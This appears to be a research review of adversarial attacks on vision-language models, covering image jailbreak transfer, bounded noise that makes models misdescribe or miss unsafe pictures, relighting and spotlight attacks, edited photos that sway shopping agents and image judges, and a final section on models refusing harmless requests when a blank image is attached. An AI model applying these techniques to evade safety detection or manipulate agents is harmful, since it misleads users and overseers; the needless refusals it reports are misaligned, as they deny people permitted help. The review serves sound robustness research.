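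### Jailbreak images that fail to transfer

Early evidence suggested that image jailbreaks transfer poorly between VLMs. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine et al., 2024) used gradients to make jailbreak images and tested them on more than 40 open VLMs. Every image worked on the model it was made for but had little or no effect on others, even when the two models shared a vision encoder or a language model. An image made using eight VLMs together jailbroke all eight but failed on every other model tested.

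Schaeffer and colleagues found some transfer between VLMs that started from identical components and differed only in some extra training data. An image made for one of these models raised a score for harmful and helpful answers on the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the original target. Training a single VLM further also made an image prepared for an earlier version of it less effective. Preparing an image on eight models closely related to the target often worked very well, but an attacker is unlikely to have eight such models for a commercial target. Schaeffer and colleagues say they do not claim that transferable attacks are impossible.

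Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, a follow-up with some of the same researchers. They distinguish changes to a model's input from changes to its internal representations. Suppose a network computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its representation of the input and w turns that representation into an output. A second network can compute the same function with the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix.

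Any change to the input x then affects both networks equally, so the attack transfers perfectly. But a change δ made directly to the representation shifts the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions and δ is the best attack on the first network, the second network's output is as likely to move in the opposite direction as in the same one. The ratio of the second shift to the first has an average size of roughly √(2/(πH)), or about 1.2% in 4,096 dimensions.

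Gupta and colleagues argue that an image reaches the language model inside a VLM almost as a direct change to its representations, because the image arrives through the projector, whereas text is the language model's ordinary input. As this account predicts, some text jailbreaks prepared on two VLMs transferred to others in the same collection, with success rates from 0% to 100% depending on the target. Image jailbreaks transferred when the models' representations after the projector were similar enough. Gupta and colleagues' proof covers only networks that compute identical functions, which real VLMs do not.

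### Noise that changes what a model sees

Attacks transfer much better when the attacker wants a VLM to misdescribe a picture. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added bounded noise to photographs so that models would describe a different, chosen scene. They prepared the noise on three CLIP models. An attack counted as successful if a judging model rated the similarity between the VLM's descriptions of the attack image and the chosen scene above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

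The O-Attack method succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten commercial models, including 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1. Two attacks from 2025 that used the same surrogate models averaged 36.2% and 44.0%, and the best competing attack averaged 65.5%. Halving the noise budget cut O-Attack's average on six of the models from 81.4% to 47.7%. More reasoning was not a reliable defence. On GPT-5.5, the success rate was 64% without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort.

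These results are compatible with the failure of image jailbreaks. The noise only has to mislead the vision encoder to make a model misdescribe a picture, and encoders seem to represent pictures in fairly similar ways. Nie and colleagues found that some late layers of a CLIP surrogate and a target VLM arranged the same pictures similarly. A jailbreak also has to change the language model's behaviour, which appears to depend much more on the particular model.

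Misdescribing a picture can still cause a safety failure. Nie and colleagues asked models whether pictures contained a given category of unsafe content. Their noise cut the share of unsafe pictures detected from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. The models no longer understood the pictures and described violent scenes as, for example, people walking near a wall, so this is not a comprehension–safety gap.

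*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes the most similar of these attacks to STM. The attack averages gradients over copies of the attack image with different exposure and white balance. This is meant to make the noise depend less on "surrogate-specific visual statistics", which is much the same reasoning as in STM. Here too, the only change to the finished picture is bounded noise. The varied copies are one of several components, alongside new ways of matching parts of the attack image to parts of the chosen scene, so the full attack's lead over earlier methods does not show how much style contributes.

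### Later jailbreaks

Reports of better jailbreak transfer need more careful reading. *FORCE* (Lin, Paren and colleagues, 2025) found that standard jailbreak images depend on fine detail and stop working after very small changes to the surrogate's weights. Its method reduces this dependence. The table gives the range of success rates (%) across three sets of harmful requests. A request counted as a success if any of up to 100 attack images worked.

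| Target | Standard attack | FORCE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0–1 | 1–3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1–3 | 1–5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4–16 | 6–19 |

Lin and colleagues report an average improvement of 70% on these models, but that is relative to very low starting rates. With a single image per request, FORCE succeeded on 0% to 3% of one set.

Cui and colleagues report much higher rates, mostly on smaller open models. They prepared one image on a single surrogate and used it for every request. On five unseen VLMs, the average success rate rose from 6.0% without an attack to 52.2% on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions. On two other sets, where the models often answered harmful requests even without an attack, it rose from 40.6% to 71.1% and from 35.1% to 58.5%. On three small commercial models and a milder selection of requests, the average rose from 20.0% to 32.3%.

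Cui and colleagues built the image in this attack from random pixels rather than by adding faint noise to a photograph, and it ended up with visible patterns resembling letters. They also changed the wording of the requests, which accounts for part of the effect. On four unseen models, the new wording without an image succeeded on 25.5% of AdvBench requests. Adding an image prepared without input transformations or smoothing raised this only to 29.9%. The rate was 57.6% when the image was prepared with smoothing and with random shifts, rotations and resizing.

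## Relighting scenes to mislead vision-language models

The Illumination Transformation Attack (ITA), unlike STM, gives the target model the restyled picture itself. In *When Lighting Deceives*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) change the light in a photograph and try to leave every object unchanged, so that a VLM misnames or misdescribes a scene that people would still recognise.

### A sum of light sources

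ITA describes the lighting of a picture as several point sources. Each source has a position, a peak intensity I and a radius r, which sets how far its light spreads. The light at a point z is

F(z) = Σ Iᵢ · exp(−dᵢ² / 2rᵢ²),

where dᵢ is the distance from z to source i. At a distance of r the exponent is −1/2, and exp(−1/2) is about 0.61, so the light has fallen to 61% of its peak. At 2r it has fallen to 14%, and at 3r to 1%. The contributions add up, so a point at distance r from two equal sources receives 1.21 times the peak of either one. The result is a smooth map of brightness, whereas many earlier lighting attacks brightened or darkened a patch with a sharp edge.

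IC-Light, a diffusion model for relighting pictures, then redraws the photograph to match the map. This gives more believable shading than brightening pixels, but because the model redraws the whole picture, it may change more than the light.

### Searching without gradients

Gradients are hard to get through IC-Light's many steps of generation, so Liu and colleagues use an evolutionary search instead:

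1. The search draws a batch of lighting arrangements at random from a bell-shaped distribution.
2. IC-Light relights the photograph with each arrangement, and a CLIP model estimates how probable the correct label is for each result.
3. The search moves the distribution towards the arrangements that did best, and repeats the process.

The relighting attack in *When Lighting Deceives* needs CLIP's output probabilities but not access to the model's internals. Its search takes about 40 minutes of GPU time per photograph, according to the paper's supplement.

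Two further terms are meant to keep the lighting reasonable. One stops the sources from collapsing into a single spot. The other, LPIPS, keeps the relit picture x′ close to the original x by comparing their activations in an existing image network:

LPIPS(x, x′) = Σ ‖f_l(x) − f_l(x′)‖²,

where f_l gives the activations at layer l and the sum runs over the layers. LPIPS tracks human judgements of similarity better than pixel distance does. It is only a penalty, though, so a picture can stray further from the original if it fools CLIP well enough. The published formula also adds LPIPS to a total that the search maximises, which would reward straying. This is presumably a sign error in the write-up.

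### Random light and optimised light

Liu and colleagues relit 300 photographs of 30 kinds of object from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. Four versions of CLIP then chose a label for each picture from a list of 80. As a baseline, they also relit the photographs with random lighting not tuned against a model. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Original | Random relighting | Optimised relighting |
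|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97 | 71 | 46 |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98 | 81 | 64 |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98 | 93 | 84 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93 | 67 | 51 |

On average, optimised lighting lowered scores by 35 points and random lighting by about 19, so roughly half of the drop requires no search for effective lighting. The largest model, EVA-CLIP, had the smallest drop.

Some of the loss under random lighting may come from IC-Light's redrawing of the image rather than from the light itself. Liu and colleagues report no control for this, unlike Xu and colleagues, who checked that redrawing alone was harmless in their feature-space attack.

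Ordinary changes in brightness seem to matter much less. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine open VLMs from newer families, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, on altered versions of MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures. Strong darkening lowered scores by an average of 1.6 points, but a mild frosted-glass blur lowered them by 8.1, and some resampling and warping lowered them by up to 34. This sensitivity to small spatial distortions makes the missing control more important, because redrawing a picture can easily disturb fine detail. However, uniform darkening is a gentler test than several uneven lights, and the newer models may be more robust.

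### From CLIP to models that answer in text

Liu and colleagues also gave pictures tuned on CLIP encoders to VLMs that write captions and answer questions. GPT-4 scored the captions for consistency and the answers for correctness. The table gives both scores as percentages for LLaVA-1.6, InstructBLIP and two versions of BLIP-2 with different vision encoders.

| Model and vision encoder | Captions, original | Captions, random | Captions, optimised | Answers, original | Answers, random | Answers, optimised |
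|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6, OpenAI CLIP | 72.1 | 69.2 | 61.6 | 64 | 50 | 43 |
| BLIP-2, OpenAI CLIP | 75.1 | 67.4 | 60.9 | 63 | 48 | 38 |
| BLIP-2, EVA-CLIP | 75.0 | 69.5 | 62.0 | 54 | 51 | 33 |
| InstructBLIP, EVA-CLIP | 76.5 | 69.0 | 63.2 | 68 | 57 | 44 |

Any relighting does some harm, so the gap between random and optimised lighting is the best measure of how much of the attack's effect transferred from CLIP. LLaVA-1.6 lost 21 points in question answering under optimised lighting and 14 under random lighting, so tuning on CLIP added only 7. For the BLIP-2 model with an EVA-CLIP encoder, tuning added 18 of the 21 points lost.

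This is an easier kind of transfer than an attack on an unknown model. Liu and colleagues group the generative models by vision encoder, which suggests that the images for each model were tuned on its own encoder or a closely related one. If so, the lighting had to work on a new task and with a new language model, but not with a very different vision encoder. Pixel noise that misleads the encoder has transferred to commercial models, but the study reports no such test for lighting. All its targets were open models from 2023 and early 2024 with at most 7 billion parameters.

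A shared encoder does not fully explain the results. EVA-CLIP lost only 14 points in classification, compared with 42 for OpenAI's CLIP, but the models built on EVA-CLIP lost about as much in question answering as the others. Picking one of 80 labels may take less visual detail than answering a question, so lighting that doesn't change the label could still obscure details that the language model needs.

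In *Light as Deception*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tune the lighting directly against each target model, so their attack, LightD, does not depend on transfer between models. LightD also uses IC-Light. It lowered BLIP's accuracy on questions about COCO pictures from 86.5% to 58.3%, and BLIP-2's from 56.8% to 40.3%.

After choosing the colours of the light, LightD uses gradients to adjust the light map, which then need not match any real arrangement of lamps. BLIP-2's score on CIDEr, which measures how well a caption matches human ones, fell from 1.33 to 1.14 when the attack tuned only the settings of the light. It fell to 0.81 when the attack also adjusted the map, so this less lifelike step caused most of the drop.

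### Lights in a real room

In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) carried out lighting attacks on physical scenes. They first ran a search on clean video of a scene to choose a coloured triangle. They then cast the triangle on part of the scene by shining a flashlight through a coloured transparent sheet and a paper cut-out, and filmed the lit scene for five to seven seconds with a phone on a tripod.

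Before the physical tests, Zhao and colleagues added triangles digitally to the same 300 photographs that Liu and colleagues had used. Accuracy fell to between 11% and 36% on the four CLIP models, compared with 46% to 84% under ITA. The share of correct answers fell to 26% for LLaVA-1.6, to 6% and 10% for the two versions of BLIP-2, and to 15% for InstructBLIP. But the digital triangles are semi-transparent patches of colour, which wash out the contrast beneath them more than a real beam usually would.

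The physical results are much more limited. For classification, Zhao and colleagues report the share of video frames that a model misclassified in each scene, for a selection of successful attacks. The rates were higher for EVA-CLIP and OpenCLIP than for OpenAI's CLIP, even though OpenAI's CLIP had been the easiest to fool digitally and EVA-CLIP the hardest. Digital vulnerability may not predict physical vulnerability well, or there may be too few scenes to tell.

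For captions and questions, the evidence from physical tests is limited to selected examples from LLaVA, BLIP and OpenFlamingo. In one, a model described a bowl on a shelf as "a coffee table with a built-in sink". In others, models mistook a backpack for a vase and a computer mouse for a remote control. These examples show that projected light can cause such mistakes, but not how often. There is also no comparison with randomly placed triangles. Each triangle was tuned to one scene filmed from one fixed position, so the tests provide little evidence about how the attack would work with a moving camera or a change in daylight.

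Tests on robots provide better physical measurements. Vision-language-action models are VLMs adapted to output movements for a robot. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) tested two of them on a real robot arm with a programmable spotlight, in 40 trials per condition. The task was to pick up a red ball and put it in a bin. SmolVLA succeeded in 67.5% of trials under normal light and in none under the attack (the 95% confidence interval extends to 8.8%). Success for π0.5 fell from 77.5% to 25%, give or take about 15 points.

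The real-world tests did not include random spotlights, but the simulations did. On three sets of simulated tasks, SmolVLA's success rates were 81%, 89% and 58% in normal light, 15%, 8% and 22% under random spotlights, and zero under optimised ones. Random spotlights alone again caused most of the drop in success.

Even the random spotlights differ from ordinary lighting, because Watanabe and colleagues drew them from a wide range of colours, brightnesses and heights. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), which tests robot models under many kinds of change, found that ordinary changes of light lowered the scores of several models by only about 10 points. Models with a camera on the robot's wrist did better, because the close-up view changes less than the view of the whole room. Similar work has begun on agents that follow spoken or written directions through buildings. *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*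 describes an attack on these agents that changes the overall indoor lighting.

### Would people still recognise the objects?

Liu and colleagues' search does not guarantee that relighting preserves the content of a picture, although they write that the content is unchanged. The search rewards any fall in the probability of the correct label, and a simple way to make a dog hard to identify is to hide it in shadow or glare. If people cannot find the dog either, the attack has removed content, and the model's mistake is not evidence of a special weakness.

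*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a method for evaluating attack images with human raters, sets two separate conditions. The label people most often give the altered picture must match the original's, and they must not notice the modification. A relit photograph can meet either condition and fail the other. For example, a living room relit in purple looks edited but plainly contains a sofa, while a believable night scene may hide the sofa completely.

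None of the three relighting studies on VLMs reports testing whether people could still name the objects. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate how natural the pictures looked on a four-point scale. The original photographs scored 3.65, randomly relit ones between 2.24 and 2.56, and optimised ones between 2.11 and 2.17. By this measure, relighting makes pictures look clearly less natural, and optimising the lighting makes them look slightly worse still. ITA's pictures were rated no more natural overall than those from an earlier attack with natural light spots, which scored between 2.07 and 2.32.

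GPT-4o is an imperfect judge of whether an altered image looks natural. Fazlija and colleagues had 346 people rate images from six attacks that change colours or use diffusion models, and none of the six produced images that passed as unmodified. GPT-4o consistently flagged the images from only four of the attacks. Fazlija and colleagues recommend it as a preliminary screen. A naturalness score also does not measure whether the object is still visible.

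The evidence for LightD is weaker. Yang and colleagues measured naturalness with NIQE, an automatic index of image quality in which lower is better. In their tests on BLIP-2 with COCO images, the attacked images scored 8.4 and the originals 9.5, so the attack improved image quality by this measure. The attack also begins by asking ChatGPT for lighting that would obscure details and make objects hard to tell apart. This is hard to reconcile with the aim of preserving content, although random starting colours worked almost as well.

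Zhao and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that larger triangles start to resemble a broad obstruction. Even a small triangle can obscure the detail needed to answer a particular question. In one of their digital examples, a model misread a clock showing 12:43 as 3:00. If the triangle covered the hands, a person might have misread the clock too.

In the classification results, EVA-CLIP correctly named 93% of its randomly relit pictures, so the object must have remained visible in nearly all of them. OpenCLIP correctly named only 71% of pictures relit in the same way, so most of its errors probably come from a weakness in the model. The same reasoning does not work for optimised lighting, because the search produced different pictures for each model. OpenCLIP misnamed 54% of the pictures tuned against it, and without human labels there is no way to tell how many of those still showed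 a recognisable object.

Colour can be part of an image's content as well as its style. Watanabe and colleagues trained their robot on images with randomly shifted colours to protect it from the spotlight. SmolVLA then withstood the spotlight when there was only one ball to pick up. But when it had to choose between a red and a blue ball, its success rate in normal light was 48.8%, compared with 78.8% without this training, and most of its failures involved the wrong ball. Training that varied brightness and saturation but not hue raised success to 95.0% in normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight.

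## Photo edits that sway shopping agents and automated judges

The lighting attacks made models misname or misdescribe things, but the look of a picture can also sway a VLM's choice between two things it recognises correctly. This matters when people let AI agents pick products, hotels or job candidates, because sellers and candidates usually supply the pictures. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep, M R and colleagues, 2026) measured how far edited photographs can shift these choices.

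### Choosing between two pictures

Cherep and colleagues used 100 pictures for each of four tasks: buying a product, choosing a house, hiring a candidate and booking a hotel. The houses all had similar prices, and the candidates were computer-generated people. They edited each original picture in two ways. For the simple edit, they gave an image editor (Google's Nano Banana) one general request to make the picture more appealing. The optimised edit came from many rounds of revision.

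A VLM then compared two pictures in different versions, such as an original and an optimised one, and chose the better option for the task. Cherep and colleagues showed it every pair twice, in opposite orders, because VLMs often choose a picture because of its position. They excluded choices that changed with the order.

They describe the choices with a standard model,

P(a over b) = σ(U(a) − U(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

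U(a), the utility of picture a, is a number for how strongly the VLM favours it. Researchers can only infer this number from the VLM's choices. If two pictures have the same utility, the VLM picks each half the time. A utility gap of 1 gives the picture with higher utility a 73% chance of being picked, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Because gaps add up, if a beats b in 73% of comparisons and b beats c in 73%, then a should beat c in 88%.

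The search tries to raise U using only edits that pass an identity test I(x, x₀), which equals 1 if the edited picture x and the original x₀ show the same underlying object, person or place. Without this test, the search could replace a cheap backpack with a better one. In practice, Cherep and colleagues instructed the editor to preserve identity and had people check the results afterwards.

### Simple and optimised edits

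The study compares three ways of searching for a better edit. All three revise the written instruction to the image editor, so they don't need a model's gradients.

- VisualTextGrad has a language model criticise the instruction and rewrite it.
- VisualFeedbackDescent makes a picture from each new instruction and keeps it if a judging model prefers it to the best picture so far.
- Competitive Visual Prompt Optimization (CVPO), which is new in this study, has several judges compare two pictures. It uses their criticism to revise the loser and stops when the votes are about even.

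Nine VLMs from five companies then made the choices, as did 64 people in a separate experiment. The table shows what percentage of the time they chose each version, averaged over its comparisons with the other two. The VLM figures are also averaged over the nine models. With no preference, every figure would be 50.

| Search method | Who chose | Original | Simple edit | Optimised edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
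| VisualTextGrad | VLMs | 29.9 | 56.9 | 66.7 |
| VisualTextGrad | People | 30.1 | 62.2 | 61.5 |
| VisualFeedbackDescent | VLMs | 28.1 | 53.2 | 72.8 |
| VisualFeedbackDescent | People | 29.9 | 55.6 | 68.4 |
| CVPO | VLMs | 28.0 | 55.3 | 70.1 |
| CVPO | People | 28.9 | 58.8 | 66.3 |

Even the simple edit had a large effect, so a seller with an ordinary image editor could get much of the benefit without any search. All nine models chose optimised edits most often, whichever search method had produced them, and originals least often.

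The size of the shift varied between models. With CVPO, Qwen3-VL 235B chose original pictures 22% of the time and optimised ones 73% of the time, while GPT-5.2 chose originals 33% of the time and optimised ones 67%. Gemini 3 Pro shifted almost as much as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, so a more capable model was not always harder to sway.

Although Gemini 3 Flash was the only judge during the searches, the optimised pictures also worked on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba. With VisualFeedbackDescent, GPT-4o shifted slightly more than Gemini 3 Flash. By contrast, jailbreak images made with gradients mostly failed on models other than the one they were made for. The photo edits probably transfer better because they exploit preferences that many models share, rather than the numerical quirks of one network.

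### People and models compared

People seem to share many of these preferences. They chose the optimised pictures 31 to 39 percentage points more often than the originals, depending on the search method, compared with 37 to 45 points for the VLMs. The true difference between people and VLMs may be even smaller, because the human figures include every choice, while the VLM figures leave out those that flipped with the order of the pictures, which were probably close calls.

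The photo edits swayed people most when they were choosing job candidates. They picked the original portraits 14% to 19% of the time, compared with 35% to 42% for the original product photographs.

When the optimised pictures competed with one another, the VLMs had strong preferences, while people liked the pictures about equally. On average, the VLMs chose CVPO's pictures in 70% of these comparisons, VisualFeedbackDescent's in 60% and VisualTextGrad's in 19%. Fifty other people chose them 52%, 48% and 51% of the time, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The VLMs probably chose VisualTextGrad's pictures less often because its critic assesses the instruction and never compares finished pictures, whereas the other two methods select pictures that a VLM has already preferred.

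Most of the shift from original to edited pictures reflects a preference for attractive photographs that people share. The models' preference for CVPO's pictures over VisualTextGrad's looks more like a weakness, though the human experiment was too small to detect slight preferences.

### How much of the edit is style?

Cherep and colleagues had a VLM describe the differences between each original image and its optimised version, then grouped and summarised the descriptions. The three search methods led to similar changes. Hotel photos gained plants, more luxurious furniture, warmer light and sometimes guests. House photos changed from daylight to dusk, gained landscaped gardens and lost power lines and parked cars. Job candidates appeared smiling, in business suits, against office backgrounds. Products moved from plain backgrounds into furnished rooms or outdoor scenes, often with props or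 with people using them.

Only some of these edits change style rather than content. Warm light and dusk are style, but a suit, a sofa, a row of palm trees and a missing power line are content. Some of the edits would even be good reasons to choose differently, such as those that gave a house a pool or a patio. A buyer who prefers a house with a pool has been deceived about the house, not fooled by style. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that minor amenities may rationally make an option more attractive.

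The study's identity rule fixes the product, the person or the structure of the building, and everything else counts as "presentation". This is closer to von Kügelgen and colleagues' definition of style as whatever is allowed to change.

For the identity check, people matched ten originals with their ten CVPO versions, all from the same task. Two people matched each of the 400 pairs. Both got 11 pairs wrong, or about 3%. Ten of these showed people and one showed a frying pan. At least two of the mistakes probably had nothing to do with the edits, because the dataset contained two near-identical pans and two people who looked the same. Cherep and colleagues also looked through the pictures and marked 13 in which the identity might have changed.

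Job candidates did worse than the overall rate suggests, with ten of the 100 failing the check. The check is also easy to pass in the other tasks. A rater can match a house correctly as long as it looks more like its own original than like the nine other houses, and a new pool or garage door would rarely prevent that. The check therefore shows that most edits preserved identity, but not that they preserved content.

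A further experiment tested whether the themes cause the shift. The editor received the themes from CVPO's pictures as general guidance and applied them in one step to new pictures. The results beat the simple edits in three of the four tasks, the exception being products. When the guidance was specific to each type of product, VLMs chose the new versions 59% of the time and the simple edits 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the editor applied all the themes together, the experiment cannot show how much lighting or colour contributes by itself.

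### Tests that keep the content fixed

Web pages allow a cleaner test because their styling code is separate from their text and pictures. *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) changed only the styling of one item on saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and NPR. Four VLM-based agents then scrolled through the pages and clicked on an item, with 50 trials for each variant.

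Adding a coloured background to an item raised its click rate by 11.7 percentage points on average. OpenAI's agent clicked the unaltered item in 36% of trials, and in 47% to 50% when it had one of the most effective background colours. Font and text colour had no consistent effect. Blurring only the item's photograph rarely mattered, but agents clicked the item much less often when all of it was blurred, including the text, so they evidently relied heavily on the text.

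Agents also clicked larger items more often and items further down the page less often. Size and position are more layout than style, but the background colour results show that a style change can shift an agent's choice when the words, photographs and prices stay the same.

The effect can differ greatly between models. In *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* (2026), Ide, Yamada and colleagues showed four small open VLMs pictures of short sentences that mixed positive and negative words. The models labelled each sentence positive (1), neutral (0) or negative (−1). Colouring some of the words moved Qwen2-VL-7B's average score by up to 0.42 in one direction and 0.48 in the other, but it moved the average of one version of LLaVA by no more than 0.03. When one half of a longer sentence held all the positive words and the other half all the negative ones, Qwen2-VL-7B always followed the second half, and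 colour made no difference. The influence of style therefore depended on whether the model had another simple cue to follow.

Other evidence suggests that models' preferences between products are fairly stable. Kim, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Seeing Like a Shopper*, rendered shop shelves so that they could vary the products, positions, letter labels, viewpoints and prices independently. The VLMs favoured the letter A and certain positions in the image, but after the researchers corrected for these biases, preferences between products held across viewpoints. A new viewpoint is a milder change than a professionally staged photograph, so this finding does not conflict with the results of *Visual Persuasion*.

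### Evening out the pictures before the choice

Cherep and colleagues also tested a defence called visual normalisation. Before the model chooses, an image editor evens out features across both pictures that should not affect the decision, such as background and lighting. This makes the options look more alike, whereas other defences remove style from each picture separately or train a model to ignore it.

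One pass slightly reduced the VLMs' preference for optimised pictures over originals. Three passes brought their choices closer to even, but some of the preference remained. The VLMs also changed their choices more often when the order of the pictures changed, as one would expect if the two had become harder to tell apart.

The effect on people was similar. The study's regression results show how often they chose the optimised picture over the original. Forty people saw the normalised pictures, and the figures used for comparison come from the earlier experiment.

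| Task | Without normalisation | After three passes |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 72% | 57% |
| Houses | 76% | 57% |
| Job candidates | 83% | 58% |
| Products | 66% | 50% |

Averaged over the four tasks, the share fell from 74% to 55%, so about a fifth of the optimised picture's advantage remained.

Similarity measures show that normalisation moved the optimised pictures back towards their originals, but also gave the originals some features of the optimised pictures. An honest seller's photograph may therefore acquire a flattering setting. An agent that relies on normalised pictures is comparing two generated images, and it would need some assurance that the editor had not removed a real defect or advantage along with the staging.

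### Judges that score generated images

VLMs also judge pictures from image generators. Developers use the scores to rank and train generators, so a trick that raises scores could distort both. *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested eight such judges on 500 generated pictures spanning people, animals, illustrations, indoor scenes and outdoor scenes. The judges scored how well each picture matched a written instruction. Many pictures were deliberately mismatched, such as one showing four flamingos when the instruction asked for three.

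Hwang and colleagues then altered the pictures without correcting these mistakes. They raised the brightness, changed the midtones (gamma correction), added a black border (padding) or wrote the instruction across the picture. The table gives each judge's average score over the five subjects and the change in points after each manipulation. Humans gave the original pictures an average score of 2.57 out of 5.

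| Judge | Original score | Brightness | Gamma | Padding | Inserted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.81 | +0.05 | +0.03 | +0.08 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.63 | +0.07 | +0.07 | +0.12 | +0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.28 | +0.03 | +0.07 | +0.03 | +0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.55 | +0.07 | +0.07 | +0.05 | +0.21 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.34 | +0.13 | +0.06 | +0.13 | +0.82 |

Brightness and gamma adjustments, the manipulations that most clearly change style, had small effects. The inserted instruction usually had a larger effect, but written words are content. Hwang and colleagues report changes as percentages, which can make them look large because the original scores were low. For example, a 78% increase for GPT-4o on animal pictures with boxes drawn around the objects was a rise from 0.67 to 1.19.

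They also count how often a manipulation raised a judge's average score for a subject. The rate was 65% for GPT-4o-mini, the lowest among the eight judges, and 68% for GPT-4o. But if the manipulations did nothing, random variation would raise the average about half the time, so these two rates are weaker evidence than they seem.

Small shifts in score can change the result of a close comparison. When GPT-4.1-mini compared pairs of pictures generated from the same instruction, manipulating one set reversed which set won more often for four of the five subjects. Telling the judge to ignore superficial changes barely helped. Brightness edits raised its scores by 5.9% with the standard prompt and by 6.2% with the warning.

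Combining two manipulations added little. For GPT-4.1-mini, the best single manipulation raised the average score by 0.06 to 0.23 points, depending on the subject, and the best pair raised it by a further 0.01 to 0.08. Hwang and colleagues tried every pair and reported the strongest one for each subject, so part of the extra gain may be luck. Two manipulations together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, so there is no sign that one makes another more powerful. Hwang and colleagues suggest that stacking three or more could distort scores further, but they did not test this.

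### Bias or noise

A judge may give a different score just because it is rating the picture a second time. A manipulation may also make the picture worse, in which case a lower score is correct. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) point out that Hwang and colleagues did not verify that their manipulations were harmless. Huang's team studied five judges, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, using 1,196 edited pictures. They checked with people and with other models that each manipulation left the quality of the edit unchanged, and measured how much each judge's ratings varied without any manipulation.

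On this stricter test, changing the colour saturation never moved any judge's ratings by clearly more than that judge's own noise. Changing the brightness moved GPT-5.5's ratings by an average of 0.7 to 0.9 points out of 10, but asking it to rate the same picture again moved them by about 0.9 to 1.0. Added content again mattered more than style, since a sticker covering at most 4% of the picture had a larger effect than any change to the whole image, for every judge and every type of rating.

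This does not rule out a small bias from brightness. Huang and colleagues note that a shift can be smaller than the noise on single pictures and still be consistently in one direction, which would show up in averages like those of Hwang and colleagues. The order of the pictures was a much bigger problem for some judges. Swapping two candidates reversed 60.9% of one judge's decisions, compared with 10.5% when the same pair was repeated in the same order.

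Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested 26 judges that rate answers to questions about pictures. Their stability score compares the rating y of an answer with the rating ŷ after a change to the picture that should not matter. On a ten-point scale it is the average of

1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, 10 − y).

If a rating moves from 8 to 7, the stability score is 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86. For visual transformations that keep the meaning, GPT-5.1 scored 0.87, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.89, so ratings often moved by about a point. The score does not show whether ratings rose or fell, and it cannot show how much of the movement the transformations caused unless the judges' ordinary variation is subtracted.

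A judge whose scores barely change under simple manipulations can still be easy to attack. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026), Wang, Pang and colleagues tested two small open VLMs with six ways of scoring pictures. On a 100-point scale, black padding changed the average scores by less than 0.6 points in either direction, even with the scoring method from *Fooling the LVLM Judges*. Inserted text raised them by up to 7.9 points, and faint noise tuned with a model's gradients raised them by up to 36. The pictures already had high scores, which left less room for an increase, but this limit applied to all three manipulations.

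## Refusals that change with irrelevant image properties

Image properties that have nothing to do with a request can change whether a model answers it. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a plain white image. Attaching it made several models refuse many more harmless requests.

### One request, with and without a canvas

Zhang and colleagues sent each request twice with identical text, once alone and once with the canvas. They used the same image file for every request in a test, so the image gave no information about any particular request. A model whose refusals depend only on the content of the request should therefore treat both versions alike.

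They used three sets of 100 harmless requests, in what they took to be rising order of sensitivity:

- Neutral instructions came from AlpacaEval, a general test of how well models follow instructions.
- Borderline requests came from OR-Bench, a collection of questions that sound harmful but are not.
- Topic-matched requests came from JailbreakBench, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics.

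Another language model, GPT-5 mini, judged which responses were refusals. The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused, first without the canvas and then with it.

| Model | Neutral | Borderline | Topic-matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 2 | 12 → 63 | 3 → 36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 → 2 | 12 → 46 | 4 → 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 → 14 | 11 → 34 | 11 → 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 → 2 | 16 → 13 | 11 → 18 |

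Three of the four models refused far more borderline requests with the canvas, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did not. Refusals of neutral requests barely changed, except on Flash-Lite. The canvas seems to lower the threshold at which a model treats a request as too risky, which mainly affects requests already near that threshold.

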